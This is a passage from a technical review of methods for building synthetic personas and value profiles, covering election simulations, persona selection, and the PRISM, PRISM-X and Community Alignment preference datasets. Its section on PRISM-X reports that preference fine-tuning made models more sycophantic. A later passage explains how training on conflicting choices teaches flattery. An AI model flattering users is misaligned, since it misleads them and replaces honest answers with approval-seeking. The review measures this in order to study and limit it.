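Generators also link attributes that nobody asked them to link. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models supply attributes such as gender, occupation and political orientation for personas with given personality traits. The personas leaned towards Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. In several models, setting the trait "psychoticism" to its maximum produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary personas.

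### The Columbia study

Li and colleagues at Columbia University measured how the error grows as the generator writes more. They used census tables to sample 1,000 people per state, each described by age, sex, race and state, then had six open models add detail at three levels. Including the personas with only census data, this produced about a million personas.

| Level | What the generator adds |
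|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing |
| Objective | 16 fields, such as income, education and health insurance, mostly chosen from fixed lists |
| Subjective | 14 more fields, including personality scores, ideology, party, religion and lifestyle |
| Descriptive | A free-form description, written directly from the census attributes |

A language model then voted as each persona in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes for 2024, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. The vote moved towards the Democrats as the model generated more detail, and with free-form descriptions every state voted Democratic, whereas Donald Trump won 31 states in the real election. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data.

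Li and colleagues also used the first 500 questions of OpinionQA, which cover 15 topics and come with real Americans' answers. They again report that generated content made the bias worse, with larger differences between the levels on some topics than on others. On a further 20 questions, personas with more generated detail more often chose an expensive green car over a cheap ordinary one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Those questions have no human answers to compare with, so the results can't show whether this shift is an error.

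The wording of the personas partly explains this. In automatic scoring, the personas became more positive and more subjective as the generator wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent in the free-form descriptions, and words for hardship were largely missing, although real populations include many people who are lonely, ill or angry.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) repeated part of the election test in nine states with a newer answering model. Census-only personas picked the right winner in eight states, while personas with the objective fields did so in only five. The personas with the objective fields voted Democratic at a higher rate than the census-only personas in all nine states. This difference is a little surprising, because those fields contain no opinions and the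 generator mostly had to choose from fixed lists.

Eight out of nine overstates how well the census-only personas matched real voters. In California, 98.2 per cent of these personas voted for Kamala Harris and none for Trump, while the real shares were 58.7 and 38.5 per cent. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83 per cent of real Black voters. Leaving out generated detail reduced the drift, but the answering model still gave nearly unanimous answers within each group.

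### What the study cannot separate

The Columbia design shows what happens when a model reads more generated text, but not how much of the error comes from the text and how much from the model's interpretation of it. The generator may have produced too many liberals, or a fair mix of people whom the answering model treated as liberal because they sounded warm and community-minded. Li and Yao say their results are open to both explanations.

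Li and colleagues tried to rule out a single faulty model by having the models answer for each other's personas, and the pattern persisted. But models trained on similar text may share the same assumptions, in which case swapping models wouldn't reveal the cause. Yi-34B, a model outside the main six, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election, so the leftward drift isn't universal.

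The missing control is a set of personas with the same amount of detail, all of it true. Another of Li and Yao's tests comes close. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 33 facts about each of 100 real respondents to a Pew survey and had it predict their views on health care. Adding 30 facts about the same people's health habits and beliefs raised accuracy on all four questions, for example from 0.59 to 0.75 on whether modern treatments are worth their cost. The sample is small and the extra facts were closely related to the questions. Still, more detail helped when it came from the respondents, which suggests that the problem is invented detail rather than the length of the persona.

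The subjective personas have a field for party, so a developer can compare the share of Democrats in each state with the share in a survey, without using an answering model.

### Selecting personas by density ratio

A developer can select among the personas the generator has written instead of changing how it writes them. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* starts with over 160,000 short personas that a model wrote by summarising real users' blog, Twitter and Reddit posts. The target for selection is about a million people's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire.

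A model first answers the questionnaire as each persona, which gives a list of 50 numbers, *x*<sub>i</sub>. The researchers then estimate how common such answers are among real people and among the personas. They do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed set of answers and adds the curves up. Each persona's weight is the ratio of the two densities:

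$$w_i = \frac{\hat{r}_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat{r}_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the pool has too few people who answer this way. The researchers keep the 70 per cent of personas with the highest ratios.

The second step is optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a persona and a real respondent is the weighted sum of squared differences between their answers. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the average mismatch for persona *i*, the chance of drawing that persona for the final set is proportional to exp(−*c*<sub>i</sub>/τ), where τ controls how strongly the draw favours low mismatches. Personas that are close to real people who need a match are drawn most often.

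A made-up example with one question shows both steps. Say a pool of 1,000 personas is asked how important tradition is to them, and τ is 0.5. The last column gives the total variation distance from the real answers.

| | Low | Middle | High | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Pool | 60% | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Density ratio | 0.5 | 1.14 | 6 | |
| After keeping the top 70% | 42.9% | 50% | 7.1% | 22.9 points |
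| After the transport step | 46.4% | 39.5% | 14.1% | 16.4 points |

The first step keeps all 50 traditionalists and discards half of the personas with a low score. In the second step, 30 per cent of real people need a traditional match, but only 7 per cent of the remaining personas are close matches, so those few are drawn twice as often. The result is closer to the real answers but still noticeably different. Drawing personas in proportion to their ratios would match the real answers to this one question exactly. But with 50 questions, density estimates are rough, and a few personas could receive enormous weights.

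The fairest way to measure the gain is to compare with a random subset of the same pool, because the pool was already better than the existing collections. On the Big Five questionnaire, which was used for the selection, the average error fell from 0.263 to 0.186 (29 per cent). On three other personality questionnaires, which were not, it fell from 0.239 to 0.226 (5 per cent). Each figure averages four distance measures with different units, so only the relative change means much. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the Big Five questionnaire.

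The gain also depended on the answering model. The average error per trait fell by about a quarter with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, but by only 5 per cent with Phi-4. This makes sense because the method selects personas by the answers a model gives when playing them. It corrects the generator's and the answering model's errors together, so a set chosen with one answering model may not suit another.

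### Why selection cannot fill gaps

The total variation distance can never be smaller than the share of real people whose answers are missing from the pool. If 30 per cent of real people valued tradition highly and none of the 1,000 personas did, no selection from the pool could bring the distance below 30 points.

A pool with only a few such people has a milder form of the same problem. Drawing the 50 traditionalists more often repeats their profiles without adding variety. If all 50 are retired farmers, the final set will have the right share of traditionalists, but every one of them will be a retired farmer.

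The social media pool has gaps of this kind. People who rarely post are missing, and the researchers acknowledge that removing harmful content may also have removed descriptions of adversity. The reference sample isn't representative either, because it consists of people who chose to take an English-language personality test online.

To represent a particular group, the researchers retrieve the closest personas from their pool and have a model rewrite them, which gives the generator another chance to add bias. One original persona is a married man of 25 with a good income who is saving for a house and values work-life balance. Rewritten as a German, he also supports welfare policies and environmental volunteering, neither of which was in the original. In an audit of 210 rewrites, human raters flagged 9 for unsupported or stereotyped additions, and GPT-5.5 flagged 12. When the pool lacks a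 group, collecting new data about its members is better than rewriting other personas.

### Other remedies

The election results favour **fewer generated fields**, but Kim and Cho (2026) found the reverse in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. They had two models each answer questions on digital services as about 8,000 personas from the Korean Nemotron set, then compared the answers with a national survey for 14 groups defined by sex and age.

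| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 18.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Sex and age band only | 22.3 points | 22.1 points |
| National average for every group | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

Removing the generated narrative made the error larger, but the short version also left out province, occupation and education, which NVIDIA had drawn from official statistics. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the narrative. Kim and Cho also cite a study based on the Seoul Survey in which narratives made the fit worse than demographics alone. The last row of the table matters more. Giving every group the national average was more accurate than either kind of persona, so the differences between groups that the models produced did more harm than good. (A small human sample can correct such estimates, at a price discussed later.)

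A sensible rule is to keep a generated field only if it improves the match with real answers on the subject in question.

**Several generators.** Mixing generators cancels errors only where they run in opposite directions. If one overstates support for a policy by 12 points and another by 8, an equal mix is still 10 points too high. The evidence is indirect but not encouraging. The Columbia drift appeared across the main models. In the population-alignment tests, personas written entirely by Qwen, Llama, Phi-4 or GPT-4o had average errors between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Big Five, compared with 0.26 for the random subset based on real posts. Changing the source material made more difference than changing the generator. A second generator is still useful for detecting errors, because when two generators disagree on a field, at least one is wrong.

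**Fields fixed by data.** Taking a field from real data removes the generator's part of the error in that field, and is often easy. Nearly all of the 16 objective fields in the Columbia study are also in American Community Survey microdata, so a developer can copy them from a real person's row. The developer can take ideology, party and religion from a survey respondent with similar demographics. The answering model may still draw wrong conclusions from true facts, as the unanimous vote for Harris among simulated Black voters shows.

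**Tests on held-out human answers** don't correct bias, but developers need them to tell whether the other remedies worked. The researchers would have missed the fall from a 29 per cent gain to a 5 per cent gain if they had tested only on the questionnaire they had used for selection. Taday Morocho and colleagues observe that most work on personas has instead checked whether they are coherent, express the intended traits or reach a good overall score.

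### Testing for drift field by field

The following test separates the generator's error from the answering model's. It needs a survey that records both the field in question and some opinions the developer can hold back.

1. Take perhaps 1,000 survey respondents and hide one field, such as ideology. Have the generator fill it in from the rest of the record.
2. Compare the generated values with the real ones, overall and within the main groups. Use total variation distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for scales. If the comparison uses a separate reference table instead, record its date and population, since Song and Hong found that both can change the result.
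3. Make three versions of each profile: without the field, with the respondent's own value, and with the generated value. Leave everything else unchanged.
4. Have one model answer the held-back questions for every version. Use the same set of random question orders for all three, because order alone can matter a great deal. When Kim and Cho randomised it, the share of Gemini's personas who watched short videos rose from 33 to 60 per cent.
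5. Subtract the result for the real values from the result for the generated values. This is the generator's contribution. The difference between the result for the real values and the respondents' own answers is the answering model's contribution.
6. Repeat with a second answering model, then test all the generated fields together, because their effects may not add up.

With invented numbers, the results for one statement could look like this:

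| | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Respondents' own answers | 45% |
| Profile without ideology | 50% |
| Profile with real ideology | 49% |
| Profile with generated ideology | 61% |

The generator adds 12 points and the answering model adds 4. Leaving out the ideology field is nearly as accurate as using the real value, so a developer without survey data on ideology should drop the field. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used a related experiment to separate the effect of naming a respondent's country from the effect of adding detail to the profile.

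There is usually no real data to compare a profile's hobbies, mannerisms or tone with. The developer can instead delete the field and see whether the answers move closer to human ones. To test tone, an editor can rewrite the text neutrally while keeping the facts. Either test measures only the combined effect of the generator and the answering model. The developer should also regenerate the profile without the field, because other parts of the profile may still reveal it. For example, a persona written as a Democrat may still have hobbies typical of Democrats after the party label is deleted.

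A pool can pass the check on every field and still combine the fields wrongly, as Bae found for sex and occupation. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that agents can also predict people's individual answers well while misrepresenting how attitudes vary together. After correcting single fields, the developer should therefore compare how held-back answers correlate in the pool and among the real respondents.

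## Building profiles from real participants' stated preferences

Value surveys have no questions about how a chatbot should behave, and a profile generator that fills in these preferences adds its own bias. A developer can instead ask people what they want from an AI and record which responses they choose. Studies that did both also show how well people's stated preferences match their choices, and therefore how well a written profile is likely to predict those choices.

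### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023 and then had them talk to language models. The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The survey collected:

- demographics and experience with language models;
- a short description of their values and guiding principles, in their own words;
- a "system string", in which they told an imaginary AI how to behave;
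- scores from 0 to 100 for how important they considered qualities such as factuality and creativity.

Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at every further turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

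A developer can turn these ratings into preference pairs. If four responses score 80, 62, 60 and 35, they form six pairs, but the gap between 62 and 60 is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked models, which would leave five pairs here. Pairs from later turns are less informative because both responses come from the same model and their scores are closer.

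The importance scores show which lines of a profile distinguish one person from another. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses, with average scores between 86 and 89. Participants disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A line such as "wants factual answers" therefore gives a model little to adapt to, because it is true of almost everyone.

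PRISM is roughly representative only for the United Kingdom and the United States, where it has samples of 300 people each, with quotas for age, ethnicity and gender. Even these samples differ somewhat from the census. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, balanced by gender where possible. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Regional labels can also be misleading, since 94 per cent of the Middle Eastern group come from Israel. Outside the two quota samples, a developer can use PRISM to find varied preferences but not to estimate how common they are.

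### One participant's record

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with returning participants, used GPT-4o to write a profile of each person from their PRISM record. One published example describes a retired man, and the table shows how a developer might use each part of his record.

| Part of the record | This participant | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Aged 55–64, vocational education, never married, native English speaker | Use for sampling, but leave out of the profile |
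| Written statement | People are stronger in unity and achieve more through teamwork | Keep, close to his own words |
| Wishes for AI, as GPT-4o summarised them | Clear, factual, well-structured and personalised answers, without slang or negative language | Keep after checking against what he wrote |
| Choices, as GPT-4o summarised them | Picked concise, neutral responses over long or opinionated ones | Keep, but mark as inferred |

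A short profile could then read (the wording is an illustration):

> This user believes that people achieve more by working together. He wants clear, factual and well-organised answers in correct English, without slang. His past choices suggest that he prefers short, neutral answers to long or opinionated ones.

The word "suggest" matters because the last sentence is GPT-4o's interpretation of his choices, not something he wrote. The prompt also told GPT-4o to infer unstated or hidden preferences, so it may add preferences that aren't in the record.

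Another weakness of the prompt is that it includes the same sample profile every time, and the generator may copy parts of it into other people's profiles. The sample is a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles" and likes factual, neutral answers. This almost describes this participant, and the researchers may have based the sample on him. A developer can check for copying by counting how often phrases from the sample appear in the finished pool.

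### Real users compare four models

PRISM-X tested whether people prefer a model adapted to them. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together;
- the same model after personalised fine-tuning, which also learned something about each participant;
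- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, with information about the participant in its system message.

The personalised model doesn't read a written profile. It learns ten "soft tokens" for each user, which are lists of numbers placed before the prompt as though they were words. Each user's tokens are a weighted mix of ten shared sets. The training loss combines two versions of the DPO loss:

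$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{DPO}}(u) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(u_0)$$

The first version uses the tokens of user *u*, and the second uses generic tokens *u*<sub>0</sub>, which also stand in for people who are not in the model's training data. The researchers weighted both versions equally.

Participants completed four rounds, three on the original PRISM conversation types and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening prompt, chose the best of four responses, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. Odds and ratings in the table are relative to the generic model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

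| | Chosen after the first response | Odds of being chosen | Rating after the conversation (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Information in the system message | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's preferences in general. Individual data added only 1.5 points to the rating, and the two fine-tuned models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation. This is surprising, because PRISM participants disagreed about which model was best. In the US sample, even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice among four models. The median PRISM participant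 provided 19 comparisons, which may have been too little data to learn how each person's preferences differed from other people's.

The poor result for system messages matters because developers usually deliver value profiles this way. The researchers gave some participants' models only demographics and gave others demographics plus a GPT-4o profile. They call the differences between the conditions minimal, but ratings averaged 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the profile added. The personalised model averaged 65, which implies that the generic model also averaged about 59. By this rough comparison, the demographic prompts caused most of the loss, while the written profiles neither helped nor hurt.

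Longer responses were also more likely to be chosen, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. First responses averaged 262 characters with information in the system message, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. After the researchers adjusted for length, the penalty for system messages was no longer significant in the choices and rankings, but the personalised model still had a significant lead over the generic one.

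PRISM-X also did not test any models trained to follow written profiles, which is the comparison that matters most here. Its results therefore show only that small models without that training make poor use of such profiles.

### The rise in sycophancy

Fine-tuning on people's preferences also made the models more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. GPT-5.4 rated every conversation on scales from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than the models that weren't fine-tuned, 0.63 higher on seeking a personal relationship with the user and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

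Participants gave higher ratings to responses that showed more of any of the three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait after fine-tuning gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. Sycophancy could therefore account for perhaps a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning, although these correlations don't prove cause. Developers who train on preference pairs from real people should measure sycophancy before and after training.

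### Simulated users against the same people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, description of values and system string. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations and ranked those.

The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and

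$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings in the same round.

| | Average tau | Same favourite |
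|---|---|---|
| Participant's ratings and ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, ranking the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, ranking its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o agreed with the participant on about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet the four models' overall popularity among simulated users correlated with their popularity among real users at 0.98 or higher, so a developer who checked only the overall ranking would have thought the simulation was excellent.

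The order in which models were shown explains some of the individual errors. When GPT-4o ranked its own conversations, it put the first model shown on top 44.9 per cent of the time and the last 7.2 per cent. Real participants chose each position close to 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer simulators may do better, but many steerability tests, including the one for PERSONA, rely on this kind of role-play.

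### Community Alignment

People can express a preference only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply they see is secular, their choices will show which wording they like but not this difference in values.

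To find out how often this happens, the researchers commissioned a nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among a default response from Llama 3.3 70B and three curated responses: one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced. Most prompts concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A person's score on a dimension is the average of their choices, from 0 for traditional or survival values to 1 for secular-rational or self-expression values.

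The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to score the responses on the same scales. People's scores were spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people. The other 59 per cent preferred responses that were more traditional, or put more weight on security, than those of any model.

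This figure probably overstates the mismatch a little. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person made only about seven choices on each, while the models answered every prompt, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. GPT-4o also misjudged between 9 and 20 per cent of the curated responses. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

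Asking one model for all four responses at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", widened the range of values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one response of a given kind makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one response expressing survival values from 30 to 53 per cent. Raising the randomness of the models' wording didn't reliably widen the range.

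They also tested whether this affects training by having GPT-4o pick the response to each PRISM prompt that was closest to a given value, then fine-tuning models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat their starting versions in only about half of comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90 per cent. No people took part in this test, but it shows that PRISM's responses are too alike to teach a model about these values, whoever chooses between them. This may be another reason why individual data added so little in PRISM-X.

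The Community Alignment dataset uses this method. Its data come from paid annotators, a separate group from the survey respondents. In the opening turn, the annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
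| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People in balanced subsets | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On individual choices, for 44% of them |

PRISM is still useful because it links each person's choices to their own statement of values. Community Alignment is better for learning someone's preferences from their choices because it has more choices per person and more varied responses. A later section compares training on Community Alignment with training on survey data.

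### Inferring a profile from a person's ratings

When people have rated responses but not described their values, a model can try to write the description for them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, which a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then used to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers trained the smaller model on half of the people and tested it on the rest.

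They measured how useful a profile was by how much it reduced the prediction error. The error, or loss, on a rating is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If *g* is the information about the person, its usable information is

$$I(g) = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}, g)$$

where *H* is the average loss on unseen ratings, with a separately trained model for each term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 0.65 when the model knows nothing about the person, 0.55 when it reads their earlier ratings and 0.57 when it reads a profile based on those ratings. The earlier ratings contain 0.10 of usable information and the profile 0.08, so the profile keeps 80 per cent.

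In the real tests, profiles kept over 70 per cent of what the earlier ratings could reveal on all four large datasets. This percentage does not measure accuracy, because a profile can keep most of the information in a person's ratings and still predict badly if the ratings contain little. The four datasets covered survey opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. The "raters" in the moral judgments dataset were abstract values and duties, so only three of the four results concern real people.

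Profiles contained more usable information than demographics in four of the five datasets with demographic data. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted many answers. Combining demographics and profiles usually worked best. PRISM was one of the five datasets, but its results were noisy because it had only about 8,000 ratings.

A separate profile for each person isn't always necessary. For survey opinions and toxicity, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did. Eight profiles captured much less of the variation for hate speech and moral judgments. A developer who wants to avoid publishing inferences about individuals could try shared profiles first and see how much accuracy they lose.

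Sorensen and colleagues note that different values may explain the same ratings. Someone who rarely marks a text as toxic may value free speech, may be used to rough language or may have misunderstood the task. A profile that gives the wrong explanation can still predict further ratings correctly, but it will mislead a model on other subjects.

### Agents built from interviews

Longer self-reports leave less to infer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; since revised with newer models) draws on interviews in which an AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The interviews covered participants' life stories and views on social issues, and the transcripts average about 6,500 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes,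 and took it again two weeks later.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and had it predict the person's answers. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right. The last column shows this accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their answers after two weeks.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of participants' own consistency |
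|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The original version of this study became known for a figure of 85 per cent, which belongs in the last column. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) both explain that this is a percentage of participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. Interview agents currently score 87 per cent on this measure, but always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency an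 agent closes. Interview agents close half of that gap, and agents built from both interviews and survey answers close two-thirds.

Survey answers alone did as well as the interview, so a developer who already has people's answers to a broad survey may gain little from interviewing them instead. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, the survey had an advantage because its input came from the same questionnaires as the test questions. The paragraph people wrote about themselves did no better than a list of demographics. It covered background and personality, so this result doesn't show that a short statement of values would fail, but an open-ended request for a self-description isn't enough.

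An interview transcript is also not yet a value profile, because a developer still has to cut it down to the relevant lines.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. Economists make such inferences under specific assumptions, so PRISM calls its ratings "contextual" rather than revealed preferences. In these studies, the two kinds of preference often differ.

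Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants about the same qualities before and after they talked to the models. How important participants said a quality was in the survey correlated only weakly with how important they later said it had been in choosing a response. This may be partly because nearly everyone rated qualities such as factuality highly, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores barely differ. Participants' choices also depended on the responses available, since someone who cares about factuality can't choose on that basis if all four responses are accurate.

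People's statements are stable, however. Two years later, 92 per cent of the PRISM-X participants agreed that their original system string still reflected their preferences. It was easy to agree with their own words, and 47 per cent made changes when given the chance, though mostly small ones. A stable statement is also not necessarily a good guide to choices, as the models given these statements did no better than the generic one.

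Different measures of the same person's preferences can also disagree. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for each model picked the same favourite 72 per cent of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, matched their explicit preferences only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It would be wrong to treat this behaviour as more accurate than what participants said, because they had to talk to all four models and a long conversation can mean interest or frustration.

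The interview study has the clearest case of choices with something at stake, because its participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Adding interviews and survey answers improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of these decisions. The average error for the decisions was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, where 0 is perfect. People's accounts of themselves may contain little about how they will act in such a game, or the model may fail to use the information they do contain.

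The gap matters for training because a profile usually contains stated preferences, while the labels come from choices. Suppose a participant asks for frank criticism but picks the more flattering of two responses. A developer who puts the request in the system message and trains on that choice will teach the model to flatter users who ask for frankness. If the data contains enough such pairs, fitting them more closely will make the model less steerable.

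Before training, a developer can have a second model, or preferably a person, compare each participant's choices with their profile and flag any that contradict it. If length or flattery could explain a choice, the developer can ask the participant to choose again between two responses that are equally long or equally flattering. If the contradiction remains, the developer can ask the participant which preference the model should follow. If asking isn't possible, leaving the pair out is safer than reversing its label, because reversing it would mean guessing at a preference the participant never expressed.

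PRISM-X participants rated methods that use their explicit input, such as stated preferences and ratings of responses, at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit the profiles a model infers about them, which would bring those profiles closer to stated preferences.

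## Using chat logs and deployed system prompts

Unlike the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, who knew that researchers wanted their preferences, the people in chat logs mostly just wanted something done. Logs can therefore show which situations involve values, what instructions people give, and how they word them, none of which a survey can show. Deployed system prompts show the same for the businesses and hobbyists who set up assistants. The largest logs hold millions of conversations, but they contain much less about values than their size suggests.

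### The public collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) lists successors to both, a larger WildChat and a set of model comparisons from April to July 2025 from Arena, which grew out of the LMSYS site. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected chats that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through share links.

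*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RealGuardrails, a collection of system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a free chat service. Some of the prompts were leaked.

| Collection | Period | Size | Who or what it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses | Technical users, Reddit readers, people who want anonymity |
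| WildChat-4.8M | To July 2025 | About 3.2 million conversations in the public version | Probably the same groups |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations from 210,479 IP addresses | Hobbyists and researchers trying out models |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | Chats that users wanted others to see |
| RealGuardrails | Published in 2025 | 1,850 system prompts for training | English prompts with at least one checkable rule |

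These selection effects change what people seem to want from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of a sample of English WildChat conversations and found that 62 per cent asked for help with writing and 7 per cent for help with code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions are about coding and software. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

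ShareChat is newer, but most of its conversations come from ChatGPT. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in a language-filtered version, with 73 per cent from ChatGPT and only 911 conversations from Claude.

The RealGuardrails prompts contain an average of 5.1 guardrails, which Mu and colleagues define as rules that a judge can mark as followed or broken. One prompt, for example, tells a sales email assistant to keep a neutral tone, write to one prospect at a time and decline other topics. These rules describe what somebody wants from a product, but they reveal little about that person's values and nothing about the values of the assistant's users.

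Mu and colleagues dropped prompts that had no guardrails, and they didn't count an instruction to be humorous as a guardrail. They would probably also have dropped a prompt that only asked the assistant to be gentle and to respect the user's faith, so the collection may well underrepresent the prompts that most resemble a value profile.

Deployed prompts are more useful for showing the setting in which a profile will appear. In a real product, the system message will often contain several rules about format and scope alongside the profile, and a developer can train for this by inserting survey-based profiles into real prompts. However, when Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 conditional rules to the prompt of a real adventure game, the success rate of all five models they tested fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may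 do better.

### What Anthropic reports about its own users

AI companies have much better logs than outside researchers, but they seldom release more than summaries. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 700,000 conversations from about a week of February 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. They first had a model pick out the 308,210 conversations (44 per cent) that were subjective, meaning that a good answer depends on personal circumstances or judgment.

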